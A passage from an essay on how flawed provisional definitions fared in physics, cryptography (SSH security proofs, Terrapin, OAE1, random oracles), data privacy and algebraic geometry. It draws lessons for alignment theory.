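In *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom*, Ghins (2012) rejects the common view that the model is inconsistent. Whether it is depends largely on whether Bohr's rule replaces the old law of radiation inside the atom or is used alongside it. Malisoff, in *An Examination of the Quantum Theories III*, says that the model failed "at the first signs of complication", with helium and the hydrogen molecule. By 1926 Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others had replaced it with quantum mechanics, which keeps Bohr's energy levels for hydrogen but drops the orbits.

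### Why the faults did little damage

In all these cases, experiments could test the results without relying on the faulty definition. A spectroscope measures the wavelength of hydrogen's red line whether or not electrons have orbits. An experimenter can check whether two thermometers in the same bath agree without knowing what temperature is. Physicists who used δ in quantum mechanics could compare their predictions with measurements. Parts of alignment theory lack this kind of check.

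Physicists also had some idea of which uses of a provisional definition were safe. Dirac's rule was to keep δ under the integral sign. Bohr did not apply the law of radiation to his allowed orbits, because it would have implied that the atom collapses. Regnault had discredited the mercury thermometer, but he still used one inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the small amount of air in its thin connecting tubes. An error there hardly affected the result, and the two kinds of thermometer agreed well at moderate temperatures. When physicists went beyond the safe uses, the failures were informative. The failure of Bohr's account for helium showed where the account broke down, which is roughly what Wimsatt required of a useful false model.

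### Definitions that misled

Textbooks include the delta function, the Kelvin scale and Bohr's atom because they led to progress. Anyone who judges provisional definitions by such cases will overestimate how often they succeed, because people rarely write about the ones that failed. Chang himself says that iteration can reach a dead end, and gives alchemy as an example.

The history of temperature contains several definitions that misled people. Johann Gmelin, who explored Siberia between 1733 and 1743, reported a temperature of −120°F and insisted that his thermometer could not be wrong in the way the senses can. The mercury had frozen, which it does at about −40°F. People realized that such readings might be meaningless only after Joseph Adam Braun saw frozen mercury in St Petersburg in the winter of 1759–60.

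The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure kilns far too hot for mercury. In 1782 he defined a temperature scale by how much small pieces of clay shrink when fired. To convert it to Fahrenheit, he measured the expansion of a piece of silver over a range that overlapped with mercury's at the low end and the clay's at the high end, and concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's. According to the NYU slides on this episode, his conversion put the melting point of cast iron at 17,977°F, while the modern figure is between 2,100 and 2,190. A revised conversion gave 8,696, still about four times too high. Other methods, such as measuring how much ice a hot object melts, gave figures from about 1,600 to 3,500. None of these methods was well founded either, but people eventually trusted them because their results were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's.

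Caloric theory produced an even worse definition. William Irvine defined the total heat in a body as its heat capacity multiplied by its absolute temperature. If melting raises the heat capacity by ΔC at a constant temperature T, the heat needed for melting must then be ΔC × T. Dividing the measured heat by the measured change in capacity should therefore give the melting point's distance above absolute zero. Modern values for ice and water give 80 ÷ 0.5 = 160, which puts absolute zero at −160°C instead of the true −273°C. Irvine got −900°F. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace got values between −600°C and −14,000°C, and Dalton was still publishing estimates of several thousand degrees below zero in the early nineteenth century.

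These failures fit the explanation of the successes fairly well. Nobody could reach absolute zero to check Irvine's formula, Wedgwood had no trusted instrument for measuring the heat of his kilns, and Gmelin did not know that he had left the range in which mercury works. But later physicists recognised these cases as failures, so they provide little evidence about faults that nobody has found. The explanation is also easy to fit to cases whose outcome is already known.

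A fair comparison should also count the failures of people who insisted on rigour. In 1935 von Neumann, whose own framework had made quantum mechanics rigorous, admitted in a letter that he no longer believed in it. He spent the next two years on a replacement, continuous geometry, which he chose partly because it preserved an algebraic law that his old framework broke. According to a review quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, "200 pages of deep reasoning" led to the conclusion that the geometries suitable for quantum mechanics offered nothing useful beyond his earlier work on algebras of operators. In that earlier work he had set aside as pathological one class of algebras that physicists now generally consider the most important for quantum field theory.

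## What happens when an opponent looks for the gap: encryption

Physicists often had decades to notice a bad definition because nobody was trying to exploit it, but cryptographers have less time. They define security by stating what an attacker can do, and a real attacker gains by doing something the definition leaves out. Cryptographers have still worked with flawed definitions since the 1980s, correcting them after attacks and failed proofs.

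### From perfect secrecy to a guessing game

In 1949 Claude Shannon called encryption perfectly secret if seeing the ciphertext, the encrypted message, does not change the probability of any message. This is the condition of zero mutual information that Wentworth offers as a True Name. Perfect secrecy is impractical for most uses because the key must be at least as long as everything it protects. Each key decrypts a given ciphertext to only one message, so if there were fewer keys than possible messages, an attacker could rule some messages out. To send a gigabyte, two people must first share a gigabyte of key in secret.

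Cryptographers settled for protection against attackers with feasible computing power, and needed to define that protection. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt. They required that an eavesdropper be unable to work out the message. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) explains why this is hard to guarantee if a message always has the same encryption. If the message is a number from 0 to 10, an eavesdropper can encrypt all eleven numbers with the public key and see which result matches the one she intercepted. Even if she cannot recover a message, she may learn something about it.

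In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed randomised encryption, so that the same message has many possible ciphertexts, and defined a goal called semantic security. Let f(m) be anything an attacker might want to know about a message m, such as its first seventeen bits, and let p be the probability of the most likely value of f(m). Without the ciphertext, nobody can guess f(m) correctly with a probability above p. Encryption is semantically secure if every feasible attacker A who sees the ciphertext c satisfies

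Pr[A(c) = f(m)] < p + ε,

where ε is negligibly small. If nine messages in ten are "no", an attacker who is right 90 per cent of the time has learned nothing, but one who is right 95 per cent of the time has broken the encryption.

This is awkward to prove because it covers every possible f. Goldwasser and Micali also gave a simpler definition, indistinguishability, which cryptographers usually present as a game.

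1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
2. A coin toss sets b to 0 or 1, and she receives an encryption of m_b.
3. She guesses b.

Her advantage is

Adv = Pr[she answers 1 when b = 1] − Pr[she answers 1 when b = 0].

Since both values of b are equally likely, the attacker guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½Adv. Guessing blindly gives an advantage of 0, being right 60 per cent of the time gives 0.2, and always being right gives 1. The encryption is secure if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Public-key encryption without randomness gives her an advantage of 1, because she can encrypt m₀ herself and compare the result with the ciphertext she was given. The messages must have equal length because ordinary encryption does not hide length. Rogaway describes this as a common pattern, in which cryptographers write an unavoidable leak into a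 definition and then require that nothing else significant leaks.

### Making the definitions agree

Goldwasser and Micali proved that indistinguishability implies semantic security. Andrew Yao proposed a third definition, based on compression, under which encryption is secure if two people who both have the ciphertexts cannot use them to send each other the messages in fewer bits than they would need without them. In their original forms, the three definitions were not equivalent.

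Sloan showed this with a deliberately odd system. Goldwasser and Micali had let the key-generating program use the probability of each message. Sloan modified a secure system so that, when all n-bit messages are equally likely, it sends the all-0s and all-1s messages unencrypted. An attacker wins the guessing game every time by choosing those two messages. But the system is still semantically secure, because with 128-bit messages one of the two comes up with probability 2/2^128, which hardly affects the attacker's average success.

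Sloan removed the difference by not giving the program the probabilities of the messages, so its keys had to work for every distribution. Then if an attacker can distinguish two messages, she can guess which one was sent more than half the time when each has probability ½, so the system is not semantically secure either. After also changing some details of Yao's definition, Sloan proved all three definitions equivalent.

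He took the definitions' agreement as evidence that they were right. It is weaker evidence than the agreement over computability, because he had adjusted the definitions until they agreed. He also had a practical reason for adjusting them, since designers normally want encryption that works for any messages. All three definitions also shared a limitation of the kind Kreisel worried about, because they covered only an attacker who listens, and real attackers can also send messages.

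### Attackers who send messages

Suppose a sender hides a message by flipping some of its bits, in a fresh pattern that looks random to everyone without the key. An eavesdropper learns nothing from the ciphertext, but an attacker who can get altered ciphertexts decrypted could flip the last bit, have the result decrypted, and flip the last bit of the decrypted text back to obtain the message.

Security against chosen ciphertexts rules this out. The attacker plays the same guessing game, but she may have any ciphertext decrypted except the one she must identify. In 1990, Moni Naor and Moti Yung let her request decryptions only before she receives that ciphertext. In 1991, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let her continue afterwards. Such an attack can be realistic even though few systems decrypt messages for strangers. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a web server's error messages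 could reveal enough to decrypt a recorded session after about a million attempts.

Cryptographers often assume that an attacker has more power than she is likely to have. Rogaway defends this for the basic components of encryption, where he thinks simple, pessimistic definitions work better than complicated ones that may be more realistic. Overestimating the attacker may make a system slower or harder to design, but it does not expose anyone's messages.

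Even this definition was not fully settled. Cryptographers had several ways of forbidding the attacker to have her own challenge ciphertext decrypted. In a 2009 paper cited by Koblitz and Menezes, Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found that these did not all give equivalent definitions for public-key encryption.

### The SSH proof and the attack it missed

Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to control remote computers, and more than 15 million servers on the open internet run it. SSH sends data in packets. Each packet starts with its length, which the original design encrypts so that eavesdroppers cannot easily tell where packets begin. Each packet ends with a tag that lets the receiver detect changes. The sender computes the tag partly from a running count of packets, so the receiver should also notice if any are missing or out of order.

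In *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) showed that the standard design was insecure, because an attacker with enough control over the traffic could tell which of two messages someone had sent. Wei Dai, who later questioned Christiano's definition of alignment, had described such an attack in an email that February. The paper proposed several small changes and proved that the modified versions protected privacy and integrity even against chosen-ciphertext attacks. In a draft internet standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) told developers that software with the changes described there would "provably resist" several kinds of attack.

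Four years later, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson described attacks on the default settings of OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program. An attacker could recover 14 bits of any encrypted block with probability 2^−14, or about 1 in 16,000, and 32 bits with probability 2^−18, or about 1 in 262,000. A blind guess at 14 bits is right just as often, but with this attack the attacker knows when she has succeeded. Each attempt breaks the connection, so she would need a program that keeps reconnecting and sending the same secret, such as a password. In tests on an unmodified server, the researchers recovered 14 bits several times but did not recover 32 bits in the time they had.

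The 2002 proof left out how packets arrive. A receiver must decrypt a packet's length to determine how much data to wait for, so it acts on part of the packet before it can check the tag. An attacker can deliver the data in small pieces and observe whether the receiver keeps waiting or reports an error. Bellare and colleagues had treated decryption as a single operation that takes a complete ciphertext and returns either the message or one standard error, and their model did not include the length. Their theorem was correct, but it did not cover an attacker who learns from how the receiver behaves partway through a packet.

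OpenSSH was not running any of the versions proved secure in the 2002 paper. But Albrecht and colleagues showed that one of those versions would be at least as vulnerable as the one in use if developers added it in the obvious way. Three others resisted the attacks, including counter mode, which OpenSSH made its preferred choice in response. The 2002 paper had therefore given a false assurance about one design and supplied a good replacement for the existing one.

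The general problem had been known since at least 2002, when Joux, Martinet and Valette showed that an attacker who submits data block by block can break some methods with security proofs that cover only whole messages. Later work on such attackers left out what they could learn from errors during decryption, so it would not have revealed the problem in SSH either.

### Repairing the model

In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) added the missing features to the model and proved counter mode secure in it, under reasonable assumptions about the mode's components. They wrote that the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. In 2012, Boldyreva and colleagues gave a more general definition that applies to any encryption method whose ciphertexts arrive in fragments.

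That definition had the opposite fault of being too strict for any scheme to meet. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues reported in 2016 that it allowed trivial attacks on every scheme. They repaired it, added a definition of integrity, and used both to study the modes OpenSSH had added since the 2009 attacks.

To write the proof, they had to extract exact descriptions of the modes from OpenSSH's code, and in doing so they found that one mode compared the tag only after decrypting the packet. Nobody knew of an attack that exploited this weakness. The researchers proved a corrected version secure, and OpenSSH adopted the correction.

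The same proofs also falsely assumed that the sender's and receiver's packet counts are both 0 when encryption begins. SSH starts counting earlier, when the two computers first connect. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this by adding harmless messages to the unencrypted opening of a connection, which changes the receiver's count. She can then delete the same number of encrypted messages from the beginning of the protected part, and neither side notices.

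Deleting those messages can turn off a defence against eavesdroppers who infer what people type from the timing of their keystrokes. Combined with a separate flaw in the program AsyncSSH, the attack could log a victim into a session the attacker controls. In the researchers' scan, 71.6 per cent of SSH servers supported a vulnerable mode.

The 2002 proof had made the same assumption about the counts. The assumption was hard to spot in the 2016 paper, which left out the detailed pseudocode, so Bäumer and colleagues had to look for it in a separate text by Hansen, a co-author. Other researchers had come close to finding the gap. Cadé and Blanchet analysed SSH with a verification tool that could not store a running count, so their model let the attacker control the counts, but they did not ask whether messages could go missing. In 2015 Cédric Fournet had warned of a similar attack on a draft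 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and the TLS designers went back to resetting the counts when encryption begins.

OpenSSH's developers likewise responded by resetting the counts. They changed SSH so that an assumption in the old proofs became true, rather than changing the model to fit SSH.

### Why one definition was not enough

Nobody had proved that the modes Terrapin did not harm were secure against attacks of this kind. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) therefore lets the attacker set the packet count before the first message. It uses another guessing game, in which she can learn the hidden bit only by getting the receiver to accept a forged or out-of-order message. In one version she sees only ciphertexts, in a second she also knows the messages, and in a third she chooses them.

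The table compares their results with what was known in 2016 about privacy when data arrive in fragments. The sender computes the tag from the message in the first two modes and from the ciphertext in the third. The last two modes have built-in tags.

| SSH mode | Privacy with fragments | Integrity: attacker sees ciphertexts | Integrity: also knows messages | Integrity: chooses messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
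| CBC, the original default | Broken | Secure | Secure | Broken |
| Counter mode | Secure | Secure | Broken | Broken |
| Either of these with the tag on the ciphertext | Secure | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Secure | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure | Secure |

"Broken" covers a wide range of attacks. The attack on CBC in the last column succeeds about once in 2^72 attempts, so it is not a practical threat. Schwenk and colleagues also count a method as broken if the receiver accepts a garbled message, even though the program reading it would probably fail.

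Terrapin works against two of the newer options that resist the 2009 attacks, but not against the old CBC mode, which those attacks broke. Security, like randomness, has several formal definitions, and a method can satisfy one and fail another. Schwenk and colleagues left privacy out of their definition because including it would have forced them to label CBC insecure and obscured what they wanted to know about Terrapin.

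### Errors in a definition of key exchange

Rogaway found similar problems in his own work. Rackoff's counterexample exposed one fault in Rogaway and Bellare's 1995 definition of key distribution, but Rogaway considers another fault more basic. In that definition, two computers share a secret key for one session. The attacker controls the network and can learn the keys of other sessions. She picks a session, receives either its real key or a random one, and tries to tell which one she received.

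Both computers in a session hold the same key, so the attacker could win trivially by getting the key from one and testing the other. The definition must forbid this, so it must specify which two computers are partners. In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway counted computers as partners if their records of the conversation matched. That worked, but it seemed to depend on irrelevant details. In 1995 they required only that some way of matching partners exist, without giving one.

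Rogaway regretted the change almost immediately, because the new condition was hard to explain and use, and nothing suggested that it was the right one. In a 2000 paper, he and his coauthors identified partners by an explicit session number instead. Other researchers were still publishing criticisms of the 1995 version in 2004.

He concludes that first attempts at complicated definitions usually contain poor choices or errors, and that people will eventually find and fix them if the definition matters. He thinks these errors do not greatly reduce the value of a good definition.

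### An idealisation known to be false

In other cases cryptographers know from the start that an assumption is false. Many systems use a hash function, a public program that turns any text into a short, random-looking string. Proving a system secure is often easier if one pretends that the hash function is a random oracle. This imaginary device answers each new question at random and gives the same answer if the question is repeated, and people can use it only by asking it questions. No real hash function is a random oracle, because anyone can read its code. But the approach, which Bellare and Rogaway popularised in 1993, often gives simpler and faster systems.

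In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed a system that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. In a digital signature version, which is the easiest to follow, the system treats each text as a program before signing it. It runs the program with the text as input and compares the output with the text's hash. If they match, the system reveals its secret key. Nobody can feasibly write a program that predicts a random oracle's answer for the program's own text. But if the system uses a real hash function, an attacker can submit that function's code, and the two outputs match.

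Nobody would build such a system for ordinary use, so cryptographers disagreed about how much the result mattered. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed among themselves, and ended their paper with three separate conclusions. Rogaway replies that a proof with a random oracle is still a proof, in a model that some people do not find worthwhile. The usual model, without random oracles, is also unrealistic, because it leaves out the time and power that real computers use and the radiation they leak.

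Koblitz and Menezes, who often criticize security proofs, think random oracles have a better record than simplifications like the one behind the Bluetooth proof, which ignored the coordinates of points on a curve. In a 2015 retrospective, they found no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a real weakness in a system.

In 2025, however, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a much more realistic target, a method for certifying that a computer has run a program correctly. For any hash function the method might use, they could write a program for which the method certifies a false result. As in the 1998 example, the attack works by putting the hash function's own code inside the program.

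The idealisation is still useful, partly because people know where it is false. They can ask whether an attacker can use the hash function's code, and be more suspicious of systems that run programs the attacker chooses. Nobody could take such precautions with the assumption about SSH's packet counts, because nobody had noticed it was false.

### Whether the flawed definitions were worth having

Rogaway's view fits the repair of SSH well. After each attack, researchers could compare it with a written model and identify the assumption that had failed. Without the 2002 paper, developers might also have had no well-studied alternative ready in 2009. Precise definitions were less helpful for finding errors early, since someone still had to suspect an error before looking for it. The assumption about packet counts was in print for 21 years before anyone published an attack on SSH that exploited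 it.

Koblitz and Menezes worry that a proof can discourage people from studying a protocol further, and they see a repeating cycle in the history of TLS. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved a result about its encryption and wrote that implementations at the time were safe. His proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a required length. Two years later other researchers recovered parts of messages by observing how a receiver reacted to incorrect padding.

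The designers changed the protocol, and a 2011 proof showed that the new version was secure if a receiver never reveals why it rejects a message. In 2013, researchers showed that an attacker could learn the reason from small differences in timing. TLS dropped this form of encryption in 2018.

It is hard to tell how much these attacks harmed users. Researchers published them, and in the SSH cases warned developers first, but a spy who had found one earlier would have kept it secret. Vulnerable servers are easier to count. In late 2015, six years after the first SSH attacks, Albrecht and colleagues found about 131,000 OpenSSH servers and 886,000 running another program, Dropbear, that were still vulnerable to some version of them.

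The proofs did not cause most of this exposure. In 2009 the vulnerable mode was the original default, which the 2002 paper containing the proof had criticised. OpenSSH made ChaCha20-Poly1305 its default in 2015, a year before anyone published a proof for its use in SSH. Proofs may still have discouraged people from looking for flaws, but this is hard to test because nobody records the searches that researchers decided not to make. The evidence supports Koblitz and Menezes's complaint about exaggerated assurances better than it supports a claim that users would have been safer without definitions.

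### What made correction possible

Cryptographers had unusually good conditions for correcting their mistakes. Several groups were looking for attacks, and researchers could build a reputation by finding one. The people who found attacks often did the repairs too. Kenneth Paterson, for example, helped write the 2009 attack paper, the 2010 and 2012 models and the 2016 correction. OpenSSH's code is public, so anyone could run a server and test an idea, and a working attack made it hard to dispute that the definition had missed something.

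Developers could also replace the software. SSH lets two computers agree on an encryption mode each time they connect, so changing the order of preference could move most users to another mode. The Terrapin researchers informed 33 vendors in October and November 2023, and 28 had released patches by February 2024. A scan on 5 January 2024, less than three weeks after the public announcement, suggested that more than 3.4 million servers had the fix.

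But the ability to add new modes also caused trouble. By 2016, servers were using 199 different combinations of encryption and tagging methods as their first choice. Developers had added the modes vulnerable to Terrapin since 2012, intending them as improvements.

Finally, the failures were survivable. The 2009 attacks usually gained nothing and broke the connection, and even a successful one revealed only a few characters. More serious attacks could compromise particular computers, but researchers could still study the flaw and developers could still distribute a patch. The patch protected only against future attacks, however. It could not make a stolen password secret again, and the owner would have no reason to change the password without at least suspecting the theft.

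## How a flawed definition becomes hard to replace

A flawed definition is hard to retire because theorems, designs, textbooks and regulations may depend on it. SSH's developers, by contrast, could retire a weak encryption mode with a software update. When a definition persists after people know its faults, this is called lock-in. Sometimes people defend the definition because their own work depends on it, but it can also survive because it is convenient, because each fault seems to need only a small patch, or because nobody ever wrote it down clearly enough to criticise.

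### OAE1 and the designs built on it

Authenticated encryption usually needs a nonce, a value the sender uses for only one message. With many methods, a program that repeats a nonce by mistake loses all security. In 2006 Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton defined a sturdier kind of method, in which repeating a nonce lets an attacker learn only whether two messages are identical. But every bit of the ciphertext must then depend on every bit of the message, so the sender has to read the whole message before sending anything. That does not suit a long film or a device with little memory.

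In 2012 Ewan Fleischmann, Christian Forler and Stefan Lucks proposed a compromise, which its critics later named OAE1. It was supposed to allow encryption in a single pass and still protect senders who repeat a nonce. The method splits a message into blocks of, say, 16 bytes. Each block of ciphertext depends only on the key, the nonce and the message up to that point, and a tag at the end authenticates the whole. In 2014 designers submitted the first entries to CAESAR, an international competition for authenticated encryption. Rogaway counts a dozen that claimed OAE1 security, while Vizár (2016), in *Online AE and Nonce Misuse-Resistance*, counts 11, plus six that claimed a variant.

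*Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance* (Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues, 2018), a critique that first appeared in 2015, showed that the promise about nonces was false. Suppose a browser always uses the same nonce to encrypt text that an attacker can choose, followed by a secret cookie.

1. The attacker supplies 15 bytes. The first block then contains her text and the first byte of the cookie, and she records its ciphertext.
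2. She supplies the same 15 bytes plus a guess at the next one, so the first block is now entirely her own text. She tries all 256 possible bytes, and the one that reproduces the recorded ciphertext is the first byte of the cookie.
3. She supplies 14 bytes, so that the first block ends with two bytes of the cookie. She already knows one of them and finds the other in the same way.

An attacker can recover a 16-byte cookie with at most 4,096 requests, although there are 2^128 possible cookies. The attack works on every encryption method that meets OAE1, because messages that start the same way have ciphertexts that start the same way. A similar attack, BEAST, had already worked against web encryption in 2011.

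Hoang and colleagues found other faults unrelated to repeated nonces. OAE1 makes the block size part of the encryption method, although only the user knows how much data a device can hold or how long a viewer will wait. It leaves security undefined for a message that only partly fills its last block. It also doesn't cover decryption, so a viewer might have to download an entire film before it was safe to watch any of it. The 2012 text left the tag out of its privacy condition, which made that condition incompatible with detecting forgeries. Most of the follow-up work copied the omission, and Hoang and colleagues had to ask one of the original authors what he had meant.

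Their replacement, OAE2, lets the user divide a message into segments of any length. Each segment has its own authentication and depends on all the earlier ones. The last is marked as final, so an attacker cannot pass off the beginning of a message as the whole. Authenticating every segment makes the message longer. If authentication adds 16 bytes to each segment, a film in 10,000-byte segments grows by 0.16 per cent, but a single typed character grows from one byte to 17. OAE2's designers emphasise that it does not make repeated nonces safe either. One of the paper's two constructions, CHAIN, had a bug and a faulty proof in the conference version.

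Rogaway, who co-wrote the critique, says that speaking out against a definition can be hard because many people may be invested in later work, and criticism "impugns everything that uses it". He and his coauthors expected resistance and answered four objections in an appendix. One objection was that OAE1 had only ever been a second line of defence and was better than nothing. They agreed that a weak definition is fine if people say clearly how weak it is, but replied that the claims had grown stronger over time. In 2012 the proposers called OAE1 slightly weaker than the 2006 definition. A year later, the designers of one method wrote that such methods did not rely on avoiding repeated nonces, and by 2014 some speakers were calling them "nonce-free". Meanwhile, designers had introduced several weaker variants that they still described as resistant to misuse.

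OAE1 remained in use after the critique. Cryptographic competitions' *CAESAR submissions* lists COLM among the winners as of 2019, as the second choice for defence in depth. COLM merges two entries that Hoang and colleagues had classed under OAE1 or a close equivalent. The first choice, Deoxys-II, gives the stronger protection defined in 2006. In *The COLM Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Andreeva, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024) still say that COLM ensures confidentiality and authenticity with repeated nonces, and they cite the 2012 definition but not the critique.

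They could defend OAE1 as mathematics. Endignoux and Vizár (2017), in *Linking Online Misuse-Resistant Authenticated Encryption and Blockwise Attack Models*, found it almost equivalent to older definitions reached by another route. But as with computability, agreement among definitions does not show that the definitions meet people's needs. Software authors had less at stake in OAE1 and seem to have moved on more easily. In the mailing-list discussion *Severe flaw in all generality*, the author of an encryption library expressed interest in supporting both constructions from the OAE2 paper. The file-encryption program age uses one of them.

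### Asymptotic security and the questions people ask

Nobody had to defend asymptotic security for it to last, because it was convenient. In Goldwasser and Micali's guessing game, an encryption method is secure if every feasible attacker has a negligible advantage. Early cryptographers made "feasible" and "negligible" exact by letting a security parameter n, such as the length of the key, grow without limit. A method is then secure if, for every polynomial-time attacker and every c > 0, there is a number N such that her advantage satisfies

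ε(n) < 1/n^c for all n ≥ N.

This classifies each method as either secure or insecure, but N can be any size. A method can therefore count as secure even if it sends messages unencrypted whenever the key is shorter than a million bits, as long as it encrypts them well otherwise.

In concrete security, a theorem limits the advantage of an attacker who has a given amount of time and sees a given number of messages. Users then decide whether that limit is low enough, instead of relying on a verdict of secure or insecure. Suppose one proof shows that attacking an encryption method is no easier than attacking the cipher inside it, while another allows the attacker's advantage to be q times larger, where q is the number of messages. Asymptotically, both proofs show that the method is secure if the cipher is. But if the advantage against the cipher is 2^−60 and there are 2^40 messages, the first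 bound is 2^−60 and the second is 2^−20, or about one in a million.

Rogaway explains that the asymptotic version came first because the founders were complexity theorists, who were used to ignoring the difference between one polynomial and another. Practitioners disliked the language and the slow methods that came with it, and the two groups went to different conferences. He thinks the definition worsened this split but did not cause it. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) adds that theorists looked down on shared-key encryption, partly because its basic ciphers have a fixed size and so no parameter that can grow. He describes a feedback loop in which a field's culture shapes its definitions, which reinforce the culture in turn.

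Rogaway is not neutral, since he and Bellare popularised concrete security as an alternative. He also concedes that an asymptotic proof normally contains a concrete one, which anyone with a little experience can extract. So cryptographers lost few theorems by using the old definition. It did affect which questions they asked, but that effect is harder to measure.

In his own work in the late 1990s, for example, he could see only one reasonable way to define shared-key encryption, which was to adapt Goldwasser and Micali's randomised version. He now prefers a definition in which the encryption algorithm uses no randomness and takes a nonce and an unencrypted header as extra inputs. A definition inherited from a neighbouring field can look like the only option, as expected utility perhaps does in alignment theory.

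### Patching k-anonymity

Hospitals and statistical agencies want to publish data without exposing anyone. Removing names is not enough. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching the postcodes, birth dates and sexes in "anonymous" hospital data with a list of voters. She and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity in response. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it, such as postcode and age, appears in at least k rows. This table is 3-anonymous:

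| Postcode area | Age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| North | 30–39 | Cancer |
| North | 30–39 | Cancer |
| North | 30–39 | Cancer |
| South | 40–49 | Asthma |
| South | 40–49 | Diabetes |
| South | 40–49 | Influenza |

Anyone who knows that a 35-year-old neighbour from the North is in the table can tell that he has cancer, without knowing which row is his.

In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues patched this with l-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least l well-represented diagnoses. A year later, Ninghui Li and colleagues showed that this may not help. If 1 per cent of all patients have HIV but half of one group do, that group can satisfy l-diversity with l = 2, yet a member's apparent risk rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. They proposed t-closeness, which requires the diagnoses in each group to be distributed almost as they are in the whole table. But the closer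 the match, the less researchers can learn from the table about how disease varies with age or place.

None of these conditions covers what people can learn by combining two tables. Suppose a patient visits two hospitals about the same illness. One hospital's table puts the patient in a group of three with asthma, cancer and influenza, and the other's puts the patient in a group with cancer, diabetes and a fracture. Each table can be 3-anonymous and have three different diagnoses in every group, but someone who knows that the patient is in both groups can infer that the patient has cancer.

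Each patch made sense as a reply to the latest attack, and because patching was always possible, researchers had little reason to question the assumption that privacy is a property of a published table. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith dropped that assumption in 2006. Their definition, differential privacy, applies to the procedure M that produces the output. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

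Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely whatever that person's record contains. An old survey method meets the definition. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if that is the true answer and 1/4 if it is not. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If she seemed 10 per cent likely to have a condition, a "yes" raises that only to 25 per cent. Researchers can still estimate the share p of people with the condition, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2.

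The definition also covers repeated releases, since adding the values of ε for separate analyses of the same people gives a limit on the total privacy loss. But it doesn't specify ε, so an organisation can keep the definition's name while weakening the protection, as with "misuse-resistant" encryption. For its 2020 redistricting data, the US Census Bureau used a slightly relaxed version with ε = 19.61. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, the inequality by itself rules out very little.

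People still use k-anonymity, partly because anyone can check it by counting rows and it adds no random noise to the data that remain. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on publishing clinical trial reports sets a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09, which roughly corresponds to groups of eleven. The website Have I Been Pwned uses the idea to check whether a password has leaked. A program sends only the first five characters of the password's hash, and the site returns the rest of every leaked hash that starts with them, so the site does not learn which hash the program is checking. Users here want their password hidden among many others, so it is not always a mistake to keep using k-anonymity.

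### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

People can at least point to the wrong sentence in the definition of OAE1 or k-anonymity. The Italian school of algebraic geometry, which flourished from the 1890s until about the Second World War, used notions that its members could picture better than define. They studied algebraic surfaces, which are the solution sets of polynomial equations, such as the sphere x² + y² + z² = 1. Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques imagined many examples, guessed what the examples had in common, tested the guess on new ones and only then looked for a proof. Mathematicians still regard the classification of algebraic surfaces they produced this way as a breakthrough.

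In the usual account, the school then slid into error. *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, a message to a mailing list about formal proof, describes the school as the best-known case of one that began with careful mathematicians and slowly picked up bad habits "until patent falsehoods were published". *False theorems in print?*, from the same list, gives the example of Ugo Morin, who published a proof that every smooth cubic fourfold is rational. A cubic fourfold is a four-dimensional shape defined by an equation of degree three, and it is rational if, roughly, simple formulas in ordinary coordinates can describe almost all of it. Two later geometers saw at once that the paper had to be wrong, and a student found the error. In 2025 Ludmil Katzarkov, Maxim Kontsevich and colleagues proved that a typical cubic fourfold is not rational.

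Enriques made an important mistake much earlier, in 1905, when he published a faulty proof of what became known as the completeness theorem. Henri Poincaré proved the theorem by analytic methods in 1910, but Enriques and Francesco Severi, the school's third leader, still wanted a purely algebraic proof. They disputed one attempt after another in print from 1921 to 1949. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) quotes David Mumford, who called this an "endless and depressing controversy" and noted that nobody had an algebraic proof until 1960.

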